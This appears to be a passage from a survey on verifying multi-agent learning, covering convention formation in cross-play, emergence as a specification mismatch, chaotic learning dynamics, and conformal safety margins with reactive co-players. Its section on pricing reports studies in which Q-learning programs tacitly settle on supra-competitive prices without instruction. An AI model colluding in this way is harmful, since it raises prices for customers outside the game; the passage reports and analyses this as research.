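Some jointly trained agents do work well with partners from other runs. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) adapted simulated cars to a new city by letting them drive among copies of themselves. They then paired cars from five seeds at 48 stages of training across three city transfers. At one stage of the transfer from Boston to Singapore, the cars reached their goals in 88.5% of cases, whether or not their partners came from the same run. At every stage, success rates with same-run partners and with partners from other runs differed by no more than half a percentage point.

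Wang and colleagues attribute this to a shared starting point. Every run began with a policy that imitated human drivers, and training penalised departures from it, so the main conventions of the road were in place before the cars learned together. The explanation is plausible, though the cross-play test covered only policies trained this way. There may also have been few chances for conventions to clash, since the typical Singapore test scene had three vehicles.

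The learned cars succeeded less often when the other cars replayed recorded human journeys. Wang and colleagues suggest that the learned cars merged as if others would make room. Replayed cars cannot react to anyone, so part of the drop may be unrelated to conventions. If cars trained with different seeds did all merge this way, pairing them would not have exposed the convention.

Chirra and colleagues instead had coding agents (language models with programming tools) write policies as ordinary programs. The researchers asked for policies that would work with independently written partners, but the agents could test them only in self-play. Each agent had up to two hours, and its finished program ran without the language model. Six programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 174 in self-play and 172 in cross-play in the Test-Time Simple kitchen, where Gessler and colleagues had measured 145 and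 −81. Some programs signalled a convention, detected when a partner departed from it, and formed a new one during the game. Programs by different models also worked together.

Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that the models may coordinate partly because they learned from similar text. Familiarity with the test is a less convincing explanation, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens and still beat the earlier methods in cross-play. The programs also did well in two newly designed kitchens. Weaker models did worse, and in Hanabi the programs scored below the best trained networks in self-play.

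The instructions mattered as much as the models' ability. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest self-play score instead, stronger models produced a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.87 with the Hanabi bot that follows human conventions, and 20.25 when the model had been given a written description of those conventions. Such a description in effect replaces a convention that arises by accident in training with a specification, which a verifier could in principle check.

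### Emergence as a mismatch between specifications

People often call unplanned group behaviour emergent without saying what would count as evidence. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a definition that a verifier can use. Let F\* be the global specification, a yes-or-no test of whether the whole system does what its designer wants. The designer usually cannot derive each agent's behaviour from F\* directly, so they write local specifications F₁, …, Fₙ, typically as rewards and observations for each agent. Emergence occurs when the agents' policies pass all the local tests but the system still fails F\*.

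Altmann and colleagues argue that the original intention can get lost when F\* is split into local specifications, and again when training produces policies that only roughly satisfy those specifications. They attribute emergence mainly to the split, so perfect training would not remove it.

The main example from Altmann and colleagues closely resembles the crossing. Two agents start in different rooms, equally far from the single door between them, and each has a target on the other side. An agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching its target. The researchers trained the agents separately and then ran them together, as might happen with robots from two suppliers. Each had learned the shortest path, so they met at the door and blocked each other until the episode ended after 30 steps. In another task, the agents had to collect coins. One agent followed the other around, heading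 for coins that the other reached first, and collected none. This or similar waste occurred in 15 of 20 random layouts.

Altmann and colleagues repaired both tasks without giving the agents a view of the whole system. In the door task, they made one learning agent visit an extra square first, and the agents then reached both targets in 13 steps on average. In the coin task, agents that counted a route as longer when another agent stood on it saved at least four steps on average. Both repairs relied on people having seen and understood the failure. Only six of the ten training runs for the door task converged. Altmann and colleagues also note that designers may not have an accurate F\*.

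The door example involves no joint learning, so unspecified behaviour can arise even between agents that have never influenced each other's training. If a team settles on a convention that A goes first, it satisfies the global specification, so the definition does not count the convention as emergent, even though nobody specified it and it determines which partners A can safely meet. A wider definition is more useful for verification. It treats emergent joint behaviour as any pattern in what the agents do together that is not stated in any single agent's policy, reward or specification. Such a pattern may be harmless, and a verifier can check it once somebody has written it down as a property.

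### Prices that stay high

Agents with partly opposed interests can also settle on a pattern that benefits them and harms people outside the game. Calvano and colleagues simulated competing firms whose prices were set by independent Q-learning programs. In the main version, two firms chose among 15 prices in each period, and each saw both firms' previous prices, giving 225 states. Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither firm could gain by changing its own price in a single round, was about 1.47, and a monopoly would have charged about 1.93. Across 1,000 runs per experiment, the programs typically settled somewhat below the monopoly price and well above the competitive one. They could communicate only through prices and were not instructed to cooperate.

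To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and both then returned to the old level. The researchers interpreted the rival's cut as punishment, the mechanism economists associate with real cartels, in which retaliation makes undercutting unprofitable.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and confirmed both the high prices and the response to a price cut. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, their pairs averaged 0.668. But in 960 pairs, a forced price rise, which a cartel would welcome, also made the rival cut its price. In 914 pairs, prices ended up in the same place from all 225 states, so they would have returned to high levels after any disturbance.

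Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then tested whether undercutting pays. They held one program's policy fixed, which made the other's environment small enough to calculate its best policy exactly. A one-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but the best possible deviation raised profit by 17.5% on average. In all but one of the 1,024 pairs, at least one program could have earned more by behaving differently. They conclude that the high prices last because the programs never try the profitable deviations, which is hard to reconcile with deterrence.

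Each pair of programs had also learned its own convention for keeping prices high. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched fixed programs from separate runs, the price index fell by 80%, to 0.134. They report that Calvano and colleagues had found a similar effect in programs that were still learning, where new partners' profit gains fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered with further learning. Inspecting one firm's program would therefore reveal little about the prices its customers will pay.

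*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) still relies on the punishment interpretation, since its remedy works by detecting and dismantling retaliation. If the newer tests are right, a regulator who looks only for retaliation could miss the problem. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) makes the same point theoretically, with learning firms that reach and keep high prices without punishment.

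How much of this happens in real markets is less clear. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) cites research finding that prices at German petrol stations rose in two-firm markets when both firms adopted pricing algorithms. But firms seldom disclose how their software works, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing. That review also cites work in which the high prices disappeared when the programs explored enough.

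All these measurements describe programs that have stopped changing, but *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) points out that with constant exploration the learners never settle permanently on one pair of policies. An engineer therefore needs to know how long a high-price arrangement lasts while exploration continues, and how soon another forms after it breaks down.

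## Whether the outcome of joint learning can be predicted

How long high prices last depends on the learning process, so an engineer could try to verify that process directly. The state of the system is then the joint policy, and each step is one round of updates. A tool has to prove that training never leads to a forbidden joint policy, such as one where both robots go at the crossing. Such a proof would also hold for agents that keep learning, because it would cover every joint policy they could reach.

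The tool would need to know the learning dynamics, the rule by which the policies change. Even when that rule is fully known and has no randomness, the outcome can be hard to predict, and in some games it is impossible to predict.

### Two learners that never settle

Suppose one learner controls a number x and wants the product xy to be large, while another controls y and wants it to be small. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Feng, Piliouras and Wang (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy of Learning in Games*, describe a standard rule for such games, gradient descent-ascent, in which each learner takes a small step in the direction that most improves its own result. With steps of size 0.1, the rule is

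x ← x + 0.1y and y ← y − 0.1x,

where both learners use the old values. The new squared distance from the equilibrium is (x + 0.1y)² + (y − 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²), because the cross terms cancel. The distance therefore grows by a factor of √1.01 per step, or about 1.64 in 100 steps. The learners spiral outwards, completing a turn about every 63 steps. Steps a tenth of the size, taken ten times as often, reduce the growth to a factor of 1.05 but do not stop it.

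The result changes if the learners take turns, so that x responds to the new value of y. The quantity x² + y² − 0.1xy then stays constant, and the learners circle the equilibrium. If they start at x = 1 and y = 0, their distance from the equilibrium stays between 0.97 and 1.03. Feng and colleagues explain that this contrast is typical of the method, so the order of updates can determine whether learning diverges.

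Neither version converges, but both are easy to predict because a short formula gives the position after any number of steps. Chaotic learning is much harder to predict. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (2020) defines one form of chaos as the exponential growth of small differences in the starting point. *Learning in Multi-Memory Games Triggers Complex Dynamics Diverging from Nash Equilibrium* (2023) compares two runs that differ only in one starting probability, 0.8 versus 0.801. The runs look alike until about time 320, but by time 420 they no longer resemble each other.

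Feng and colleagues followed 400 starting points from a small square in a game of rock-paper-scissors. The points scattered across the whole range of strategies, their variance grew by a factor of 400, and their average position became a poor predictor of any single point's position. A verifier that tracks a set of possible starting points has to track this spread too. If differences double every 10 updates, knowing the starting point to one more decimal digit extends a prediction by only about 33 updates.

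### Replicator dynamics at the crossing

Much of the theory uses replicator dynamics, which biologists also use to model competing species. If xᵢ is the probability that a player chooses action i, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ · (payoff of action i − player's average payoff).

Actions that do better than average become more likely. *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) describes this as the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, a common learning algorithm that repeatedly multiplies each action's probability by a factor that increases with the action's payoff.

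At the crossing, let p and q be the probabilities that A and B go. Going earns A 1 − 11q and waiting earns it q, so the equations become

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 12q) and dq/dt = q(1 − q)(1 − 12p).

Whichever robot starts with the higher probability of going ends up always going, and the other always waits. The engineer can predict the outcome if they know which probability is higher. With starting values of 0.501 for A and 0.500 for B, A ends up always going, and swapping the values reverses the roles.

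### Random games with many players

The crossing is an unusually simple game. To study more complicated ones, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, drew payoffs at random and then kept them fixed. Each player keeps a score for every action, based on what that action would have earned against the other players' strategies. The parameter α sets how quickly old payoffs fade from the scores, and β sets how strongly players favour actions with high scores. A third parameter, Γ, measures how closely the players' interests agree. At −1 their payoffs sum to zero, at 0 they are unrelated, and at its maximum they are identical.

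When α and β are both small, only their ratio matters. If α/β is large, the players forget quickly or respond weakly to their scores and settle on the same joint strategy from every starting point. If the ratio is small, competing players tend to cycle or behave chaotically, while players with shared interests settle on one of several joint strategies.

Sanders and colleagues calculated that, when payoffs are unrelated and the number of actions is very large, p players settle on a unique outcome only if α/β exceeds √(e(p − 1)). This threshold is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. In competitive games, the unstable region of the parameter space also grows in proportion to the square root of the number of players.

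The simulations supporting this had to be small, because a game with ten players and ten actions each has 100 billion payoffs. With five players, the researchers could simulate only four actions each, and the theory predicted instability over a wider range than they observed. Some runs also looked chaotic for a long time and then settled. In cooperative teams, adding players mainly makes it more likely that there are several stable outcomes, which leads to the familiar problem of conventions rather than learning that never converges.

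In these random games, every player's payoff depends on everyone else's action. Hussain and Belardinelli (2024), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, instead gave each agent a fixed number of neighbours and found that stability depended on that number, not on the size of the network. If each warehouse robot interacts with only four others, adding more robots need not make learning less stable. This result also averages over random games with very many actions, so it doesn't guarantee stable learning in any particular warehouse.

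### Equilibria that not every starting point can reach

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some games no learning rule of a very broad type converges to the Nash equilibria. The rule must be deterministic and continuous, so that nearby strategies move to nearby strategies, and it may use only the current joint strategy, not the history of play. It can otherwise be arbitrarily complicated and can even coordinate the players centrally.

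Their game has two players with three actions each, and its Nash equilibria form a closed six-sided loop in the space of joint strategies. The loop surrounds a hole but the space has none, so moving every starting point smoothly onto the loop would be like pulling a drumskin onto its rim without tearing it. Some starting points must therefore fail to converge. Milionis and colleagues extended the result to approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. Their numerical work covers gains of up to about 0.09 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. The extended result also holds for a range of games with payoffs close to the original's, so it does not depend on exact payoffs.

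*Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar obstacle for gradient methods. The target is the set of points where, to a first approximation, neither player can gain by a small change. In the paper's example, each player controls three numbers between 0 and 1, the payoff is a quadratic formula, and one player's gain is the other's loss. The target set again contains a six-sided loop, along with one isolated point. The result covers many methods with limited memory, including those that use momentum.

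It also rules out a standard kind of proof, which uses a Lyapunov function. This function assigns each state a number that falls at every step until the system reaches its target, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Soleymani and colleagues showed that in such a game, no continuous learning rule that stays put at every target point can have a continuous Lyapunov function for the whole target set. The result does not cover randomised or discontinuous methods, or methods that converge to one selected point.

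That last exception matters because, as Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, a rule can choose one Nash equilibrium and move straight towards it. Such a rule reaches equilibrium in every game from every starting point. The theorem by Milionis and colleagues rules out only a stricter kind of convergence, which treats all the equilibria in a connected group alike. The version for exact equilibria also needs a degenerate game, one with numerical coincidences that almost any small change to the payoffs would remove.

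The practical problem with the straight-line rule is that someone must already know where the equilibrium is. Biggar and colleagues proved that calculating even one of the rule's steps is about as hard as finding an equilibrium. A step gives the direction of a line that contains the equilibrium, and they have an efficient method for finding equilibria on a given line. Computing steps efficiently would therefore make it possible to find equilibria efficiently in general, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

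They also considered any rule that converges in every game and has both steps and a Lyapunov function that are quick to compute. If such a rule existed, PPAD and CLS, two classes of computational problems that researchers widely believe to be different, would be the same. Whether there is an efficient rule without such a function remains open. The result about Lyapunov functions is already discouraging for a verifier, since a certificate that takes too long to evaluate is of little use.

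### Learning that can carry out any computation

Andrade and colleagues proved that some questions about learning have no general method of solution, however much computing power is available. Like Schilling and Zimmermann's result for control loops, theirs relies on the fact that no program can predict whether an arbitrary program ever stops, but here the learning process itself performs the computation. The proof builds a game in which replicator dynamics imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape:

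1. Andrade and colleagues start with a system of polynomial equations that Cardona and colleagues built in 2021 while studying fluids. Its state moves on a sphere in 18-dimensional space. Each input tape corresponds to a starting point and each output to a region of the sphere, and the path enters that region exactly when the machine halts with that output.
2. They extend the equations to the space around the sphere and add a term that pushes the state towards it. If r is the squared distance from the centre, then dr/dt = 2r(1 − r), so r approaches 1 from any positive starting value.
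3. They shift the sphere until all its coordinates are positive, because the next step works only with positive quantities.
4. They convert the shifted equations into replicator dynamics, using an exact translation from their earlier work. The translation adds actions to the game to represent the terms of the polynomials.

In the finished game, two players have the same payoff matrix and start with the same strategy. Their learning enters a particular region of strategies if and only if the Turing machine halts with a particular output. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every starting point and region, whether learning will ever reach the region from that starting point.

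The game is extremely artificial. The paper's upper limit on the number of actions the game needs works out to about 10¹⁷, although Andrade and colleagues expect that a much smaller game would do. They also conclude that it can be undecidable whether learning converges to an equilibrium, because this is a special case of asking whether it reaches a given set. This inference is less secure, because a general problem can be undecidable while a special case is easy, and the regions in this proof represent a machine's outputs rather than equilibria.

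### How much of this applies to practical learners

Undecidability also requires unlimited time. Real algorithms learn in discrete steps, and Andrade and colleagues proved a weaker result for these. For any fixed number of computing steps, multiplicative weights with a small enough step size can simulate every Turing machine whose halting can be settled within that many steps. Their bound on how far the algorithm strays from replicator dynamics grows exponentially with time, so they could not extend the result to unlimited computations. With a time limit, an engineer can always answer the question for one known starting point by running the algorithm.

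The outcome of learning is also much easier to predict in some classes of game. In a potential game, a single function of the joint strategy rises whenever any player improves its own payoff by changing its strategy. Any game with a shared reward, including the crossing, is a potential game. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* that replicator dynamics converge in potential games.

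This convergence can disappear when learners take large steps. In *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates*, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023) studied drivers who choose between two routes that get slower as more people use them. This is another potential game. Let x be the share of drivers on the first route and b that share at equilibrium. Under multiplicative weights, each round subtracts a(x − b) from the logarithm of x/(1 − x), where a is proportional to both the learning rate and the number of drivers. The table shows what happens when b is 40%.

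| Round | Share on first route, a = 4 | Share on first route, a = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 40.3% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 98.0% |
| 3 | 40.0% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| 5 | 40.0% | 4.4% |

With five times as many drivers, everybody overreacts to the last round's delays. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues proved that chaos can persist in large populations even when drivers adjust their learning rate according to how the routes have performed. There are then infinitely many starting points such that runs from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and move apart again. An engineer relying on a continuous-time convergence proof therefore has to check that the real step size is small enough.

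Strong exploration can also force learning to converge. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues studied a continuous-time form of Q-learning in which each agent has an exploration rate T, and a high T makes its choices nearly random. They proved that the agents converge to a single outcome if every agent's T is above a threshold. An agent's threshold is its number of neighbours multiplied by the most that one neighbour, by switching actions, can change the payoff of any one of the agent's actions. The threshold does not depend on the total number of agents. If each pair of neighbours plays a zero-sum game, any positive exploration rate is enough.

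At the crossing, B's choice can change the payoff of A's Go by 11, so any T above 11 guarantees convergence. Another condition in the same paper lowers this bound to about 10.1. At T = 10.1, each robot goes with probability 0.405, and they collide in 16% of encounters. The exact threshold, which can be calculated for a game this small, is about 2.4, but even there the robots collide in 7.6% of encounters. Below it, the two conventions reappear as separate outcomes, so the engineer can get a unique, predictable result here only by accepting a dangerous collision rate.

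*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic result for games with many players. It considers games without ties that have at least one pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which no player chooses at random. In each round, every player either switches to its best response to the others' last actions or, with some probability, repeats its own last action. If there are enough players relative to the number of actions each one has, this rule eventually leads to a pure equilibrium in all but a tiny fraction of such games, even though potential games are extremely rare among them.

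This does not contradict the findings of Sanders and colleagues, who assumed very many actions and a deterministic rule. Johnston and colleagues also do not say how long convergence takes, and it could take far too long for any real system. In the games they call connected, best responses can lead from any joint action that is not an equilibrium to every pure equilibrium. If such a game has several pure equilibria, the rule is certain to reach one of them, but which one it reaches is random. The crossing behaves this way, because after a collision the result depends on which robot switches first.

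### Questions a verifier can still answer

The simplest way to avoid the impossibility results is to predict only a limited number of updates ahead. In the example with x and y, each update multiplies the distance between any two runs by √1.01. An engineer who knows the starting point to within 0.01 can therefore predict the position after 100 updates to within about 0.0164, even though the learners are moving away from the equilibrium. Such predictions are much harder for neural networks, because even a modest policy network has thousands of weights, all of which change during training.

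For networks, the engineer could repeat the whole training process many times with different random seeds. If none of 1,000 independent runs produces a forbidden joint policy within the time limit, the probability that a run produces one is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This is a statistical test, not a proof, and it applies only to the same algorithms, settings and co-players.

The engineer could also restrict the class of game and ask where learning can end up, without predicting its path. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) studies a graph in which each node is a joint action and each arrow is a change by one player that raises that player's payoff. A sink equilibrium is a group of nodes that can all reach one another and that no arrow leaves. At the crossing, the only sink equilibria are the two conventions, each a single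 node.

Sink equilibria are quick to compute, and earlier work had shown that every attractor of replicator dynamics (a minimal set that draws in all nearby strategies) contains at least one. Biggar and Papadimitriou found games in which the two do not match one to one, contrary to what researchers had hoped. They also found a condition, met by zero-sum and potential games among others, under which the sink equilibria of a two-player game identify its attractors exactly. In those games a verifier can list the possible long-run outcomes from the payoff table and check each one for safety.

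Some outcomes can also be predicted when payoffs are noisy. In *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025) added continual random shocks to a family of learning rules that includes replicator dynamics. They proved that if learning converges, it converges to a pure Nash equilibrium, so in a game without one it never converges. They also proved that a set of actions is stable and attracts nearby strategies exactly when any player who switches to an action outside it does worse.

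Suppose each of two agents has three safe actions and one unsafe action, and the unsafe action always gives a lower payoff than the safe ones as long as the other agent also acts safely. The agents may switch among their safe actions forever, in an unpredictable order. But if they start out choosing unsafe actions rarely enough, the probability of unsafe actions is very likely to shrink towards zero. A verifier can check the condition on the payoffs without simulating learning, although it needs the payoffs and the family of learning rules.

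If these are unknown, the engineer can look for a guarantee that holds whatever the agents learn. For example, an interlock that lets only one robot into the crossing at a time prevents collisions under every joint policy. The proof concerns only the interlock, which does not learn. However, it cannot show that either robot will ever cross.

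## Uncertainty that arises because agents react to one another

An interlock works whatever policy the other robot follows. A self-driving car has no such device for pedestrians, so its engineer has to predict what they will do, and that may depend on how the car drives.

An agent on its own faces uncertainty from chance and from gaps in its engineer's knowledge. Co-players add interaction-induced uncertainty, because their behaviour may be unknown, changing or responsive. The table uses robot A's situation at the crossing to illustrate four sources of uncertainty, of which only the last two come from interaction.

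| Source | Example at the crossing | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the environment | A's wheels slip on one start in fifty | Nothing, though engineers can measure how often it happens |
| Ignorance of the environment's rules | Nobody knows how far A slides on a wet floor | Measuring it |
| Ignorance of co-players' policies and memories | B always goes if it waited last time | Watching B, or reading its program |
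| Co-players' response to A's policy | B goes more often once A becomes hesitant | Knowing how B responds to policies that A has not yet used |

When other agents respond to an agent's policy, changing that policy can change the link between the agent's actions and their consequences. A lone agent's policy also affects which situations it meets, as Marzari and colleagues point out. A robot that drives faster, for example, will have more near-misses. But the link between a lone agent's actions and their consequences stays the same, so an engineer who has measured that link can calculate what a new policy will do.

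### Why data collected in advance is not enough

Suppose agent A goes at every encounter at a crossing, and agent B has learned to wait and goes only 1% of the time. They collide when both go, so the collision risk is 1% per encounter. To reduce it, an engineer makes A go only half the time and calculates from the logs that the risk will fall to 0.5%. But B now finds the crossing free half the time, and it learns to go at 30% of encounters. The actual risk is therefore 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%, which is fifteen times the risk before A was made more cautious.

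Logging more encounters before the change would only have given a more precise estimate of B's old 1%. To measure the 30%, the engineer would have to run the robots under the new policy. If the engineer then adjusts A again, B may change again.

Foster and Young proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) that in some games, perfectly rational players who are unsure of each other's payoffs cannot learn to predict each other, even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. When a player acts on a prediction, the opponent observes the action and may then behave differently. As a result, the predicted probability of an action in these games is substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time.

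A co-player that reacts by a fixed rule is easier to deal with. If a pedestrian always steps back when a car comes within two metres, an engineer can learn that rule from encounters that cover enough different ways of driving. Data collected in advance is inadequate when it does not cover the new policy, or when the co-player's rule itself changes through learning. Researchers have made progress on the problem of coverage by extending conformal prediction, a statistical technique.

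### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a record of past errors to set a margin for the next one. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, explain the basic procedure. The engineer first chooses a score that measures how wrong a prediction was. For a pedestrian, this could be the largest distance, at any moment of the encounter, between the predicted and the actual position. The engineer then records the scores from K encounters, sorts them, and takes the one at rank

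⌈(K + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the acceptable probability of failure and the brackets mean rounding up. The score in the next encounter will be no larger than this with probability at least 1 − α.

With 19 recorded encounters and α = 0.1, the rank is 18, so the margin is the 18th smallest error. If nothing distinguishes the next encounter from the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions when all 20 errors are sorted by size. It exceeds the margin only if it is one of the two largest, which has a probability of 10%.

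This argument makes no assumption about how accurate the predictor is, though a bad predictor leads to a larger margin. The amount of data needed depends on α, because the rank cannot exceed K. Nine encounters are enough for a 90% guarantee and 99 for a 99% guarantee, but a failure rate of one in a million requires 999,999.

The argument assumes that the old and new encounters are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent encounters under the same conditions are exchangeable, but encounters before and after a policy change generally are not if the co-players react to the policy.

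### From the margin to the policy and back

A car's planner typically uses the margin to decide where to drive. If the car must stay 0.8 metres from a pedestrian and the margin for prediction error is 1 metre, the planner keeps the car 1.8 metres from the pedestrian's predicted path. The margin therefore determines the car's policy, which affects how the pedestrian moves. The pedestrian's movements determine the prediction errors, and the errors determine the margin. An engineer who measures a margin and then deploys a policy based on it changes the conditions under which the margin was measured.

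One way to deal with this is to reweight the old data, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) does to correct for how an agent's choice of policy affects the data it sees. Standard reweighting can correct for a change in how often each situation arises, but not for a co-player that starts to behave differently in the same situation. At the crossing, no reweighting of A's old logs would show that B is about to start going 30% of the time.

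Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, instead put a limit on how much the co-players can react. Their method works in rounds:

1. The engineer starts with a margin r₀ that is large enough for the resulting policy to be safe.
2. In round j, the agent runs its current policy many times. The engineer records the prediction errors and calculates the conformal margin qⱼ, which is valid only for the current policy.
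3. The engineer bounds the effect of the planned policy change. If no action changes by more than d, then no co-player's position changes by more than βd at any time. The number β is the sensitivity constant.
4. The engineer adds this possible change to qⱼ to get the next margin, computes the corresponding policy, deploys it and returns to step 2.

The third step needs the new policy, which depends on the new margin, which is not available until the fourth step. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues resolve this with a second constant L, which limits how much any action changes when the margin changes by one unit. The product κ = βL is the gain of the whole loop. It limits how far the co-players can move in response to a one-metre change in the margin. The new margin then has to satisfy

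rⱼ₊₁ ≥ qⱼ + κ|rⱼ₊₁ − rⱼ|.

If κ is below 1, the smallest solution is

rⱼ₊₁ = (qⱼ + κrⱼ)/(1 + κ) when qⱼ ≤ rⱼ, and

rⱼ₊₁ = (qⱼ − κrⱼ)/(1 − κ) when qⱼ > rⱼ.

Their quadcopter experiment illustrates the first formula. The starting margin was 8 metres, the measured value was 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6, so the next margin was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. The engineer cannot go straight to 1.31 metres because the other aircraft might react to such a large change. Reducing the margin by 4.18 metres could move them by up to 0.6 × 4.18 = 2.51 metres, and adding this to the measured 1.31 metres gives the new margin of 3.82 metres.

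The margin has to increase by more than the gap between it and the measured value, because agents can react to the increase. Suppose the current margin is 1 metre, the measured value is 1.5 metres, and each extra metre of margin can make up to κ more metres necessary. With κ = 0.6, the new margin has to be (1.5 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 2.25 metres. With κ = 0.9, it has to be 6 metres. At κ = 1 or above there is no solution, because each extra metre could make at least one more necessary.

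This method gives a guarantee for every round, including the early ones. In the experiments, the target was for each new policy to be safe with probability at least 90%, with 95% confidence that the calibration runs were not misleadingly easy. To get this confidence from 1,000 runs, the method uses the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st. The 95% applies to each round separately, so over 20 rounds the guaranteed probability that none of the calibrations is misleading is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

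The planner in this method fixes all its actions before the encounter begins. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies the same margin rule to controllers that correct the agent's course during the encounter.

### A car, a pedestrian and a group of quadcopters

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car and pedestrian. The pedestrian walked in a straight line but moved away from the car as it came closer. The researchers deliberately used a predictor that did not account for this reaction. They measured the share of encounters in which the pedestrian stayed within the margin around the predicted path the whole time, with a target of 90%.

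In a simulation where the car had to stay 0.8 from the pedestrian, their method met the target throughout, and its margin settled at about 0.78. A simpler method remeasured the margin every round but did not allow for the next policy change. Its coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the margin had stopped changing. Two other methods kept using their first measurement, with margins of about 0.54, and their coverage fell to nearly zero.

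When coverage is lost, the safety guarantee no longer holds. This does not necessarily mean that the car hits the pedestrian, especially here, because the simulated reaction always pushes the pedestrian away from the car. The same prediction error would have been much more dangerous if the pedestrian had reacted by hurrying across in front of the car.

In the second experiment, one quadcopter flew among five others trained by reinforcement learning. The margin fell from 8 metres to 3.82 after one update and 1.02 after five. If the measured value had stayed at 1.31 metres, the formula would have given a margin of 1.36 metres after five updates, so the prediction errors must have shrunk as well. The quadcopter's total reward rose from about 1.6 to 2.68, more than with the other methods.

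However, no collisions occurred with any method, including those that ignored the reaction. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other aircraft having trained together, all with penalties for collisions, so that they avoided the sixth aircraft and changed their behaviour little when its margin changed. The experiment shows that the method can reduce an excessive margin, but not that it prevents collisions that simpler methods would allow. Aircraft with different conventions for avoiding each other would be a harder test.

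The guarantee is also weaker with five co-players than with one. The researchers calculated a 90% margin for each aircraft and used the largest. This guarantees 90% coverage for each aircraft separately, but the chance that at least one of the five leaves its predicted region could be as high as 50%. In the simulations, coverage stayed above 90%.

The safety of each round does not guarantee that the margins eventually settle. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that there is a margin r\* that exactly matches the behaviour it causes. They prove that, apart from measurement error, each round multiplies the distance from r\* by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), so the distance is guaranteed to shrink only if κ is below one third. The proof therefore does not cover the quadcopter experiment, where κ is 0.6 and the bound is 3.

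The margins settled anyway, probably because they started high and then decreased. The factor of 3 comes from the formula for increasing the margin. When the margin shrinks, the same proof gives a factor of 2κ/(1 + κ), which is 0.75 at κ = 0.6.

### Looking for a margin that causes no further reaction

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) directly seek a margin that matches the behaviour it causes. Their method measures the errors under the current policy, moves the margin most of the way to the new conformal value, and repeats until the margin hardly changes. It needs no sensitivity constant to calculate the next margin, but its safety guarantee applies only at the fixed point, where another round would change neither the margin nor the co-players' behaviour.

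Binny and Dixit prove that the process converges if the product of two constants is below 1, because each round then produces a smaller change than the last. The first constant measures how strongly a change in the margin affects everyone's movements, and the second measures how strongly a change in those movements affects the next margin.

The method was tested on simulated vehicles that had to cross a circle without colliding. Only one vehicle used a margin for prediction errors in the two-vehicle test, while all three did in the three-vehicle test. The "outside" columns show how often a vehicle was outside the region that the margin allowed for.

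| Method | Two vehicles: collisions | Two: success | Two: outside (limit 15%) | Three vehicles: collisions | Three: success | Three: outside (limit 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 43% | 57% | – | 35.2% | 24.5% | – |
| Margin measured once | 0% | 90.5% | 0.3% | 2.3% | 88.5% | 40.4% |
| Margin updated in rounds | 0.5% | 96.5% | 12.4% | 1.0% | 87.5% | 11.0% |
| Margin and predictor both updated | 1.5% | 97% | 4.1% | 0% | 97% | 7.1% |

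With two vehicles, the margin measured once was much too large, and the vehicle took long detours or got stuck. With three, the margin was much too small. Because the error can go in either direction, an engineer who ignores the reaction cannot correct for it by making every margin a bit larger.

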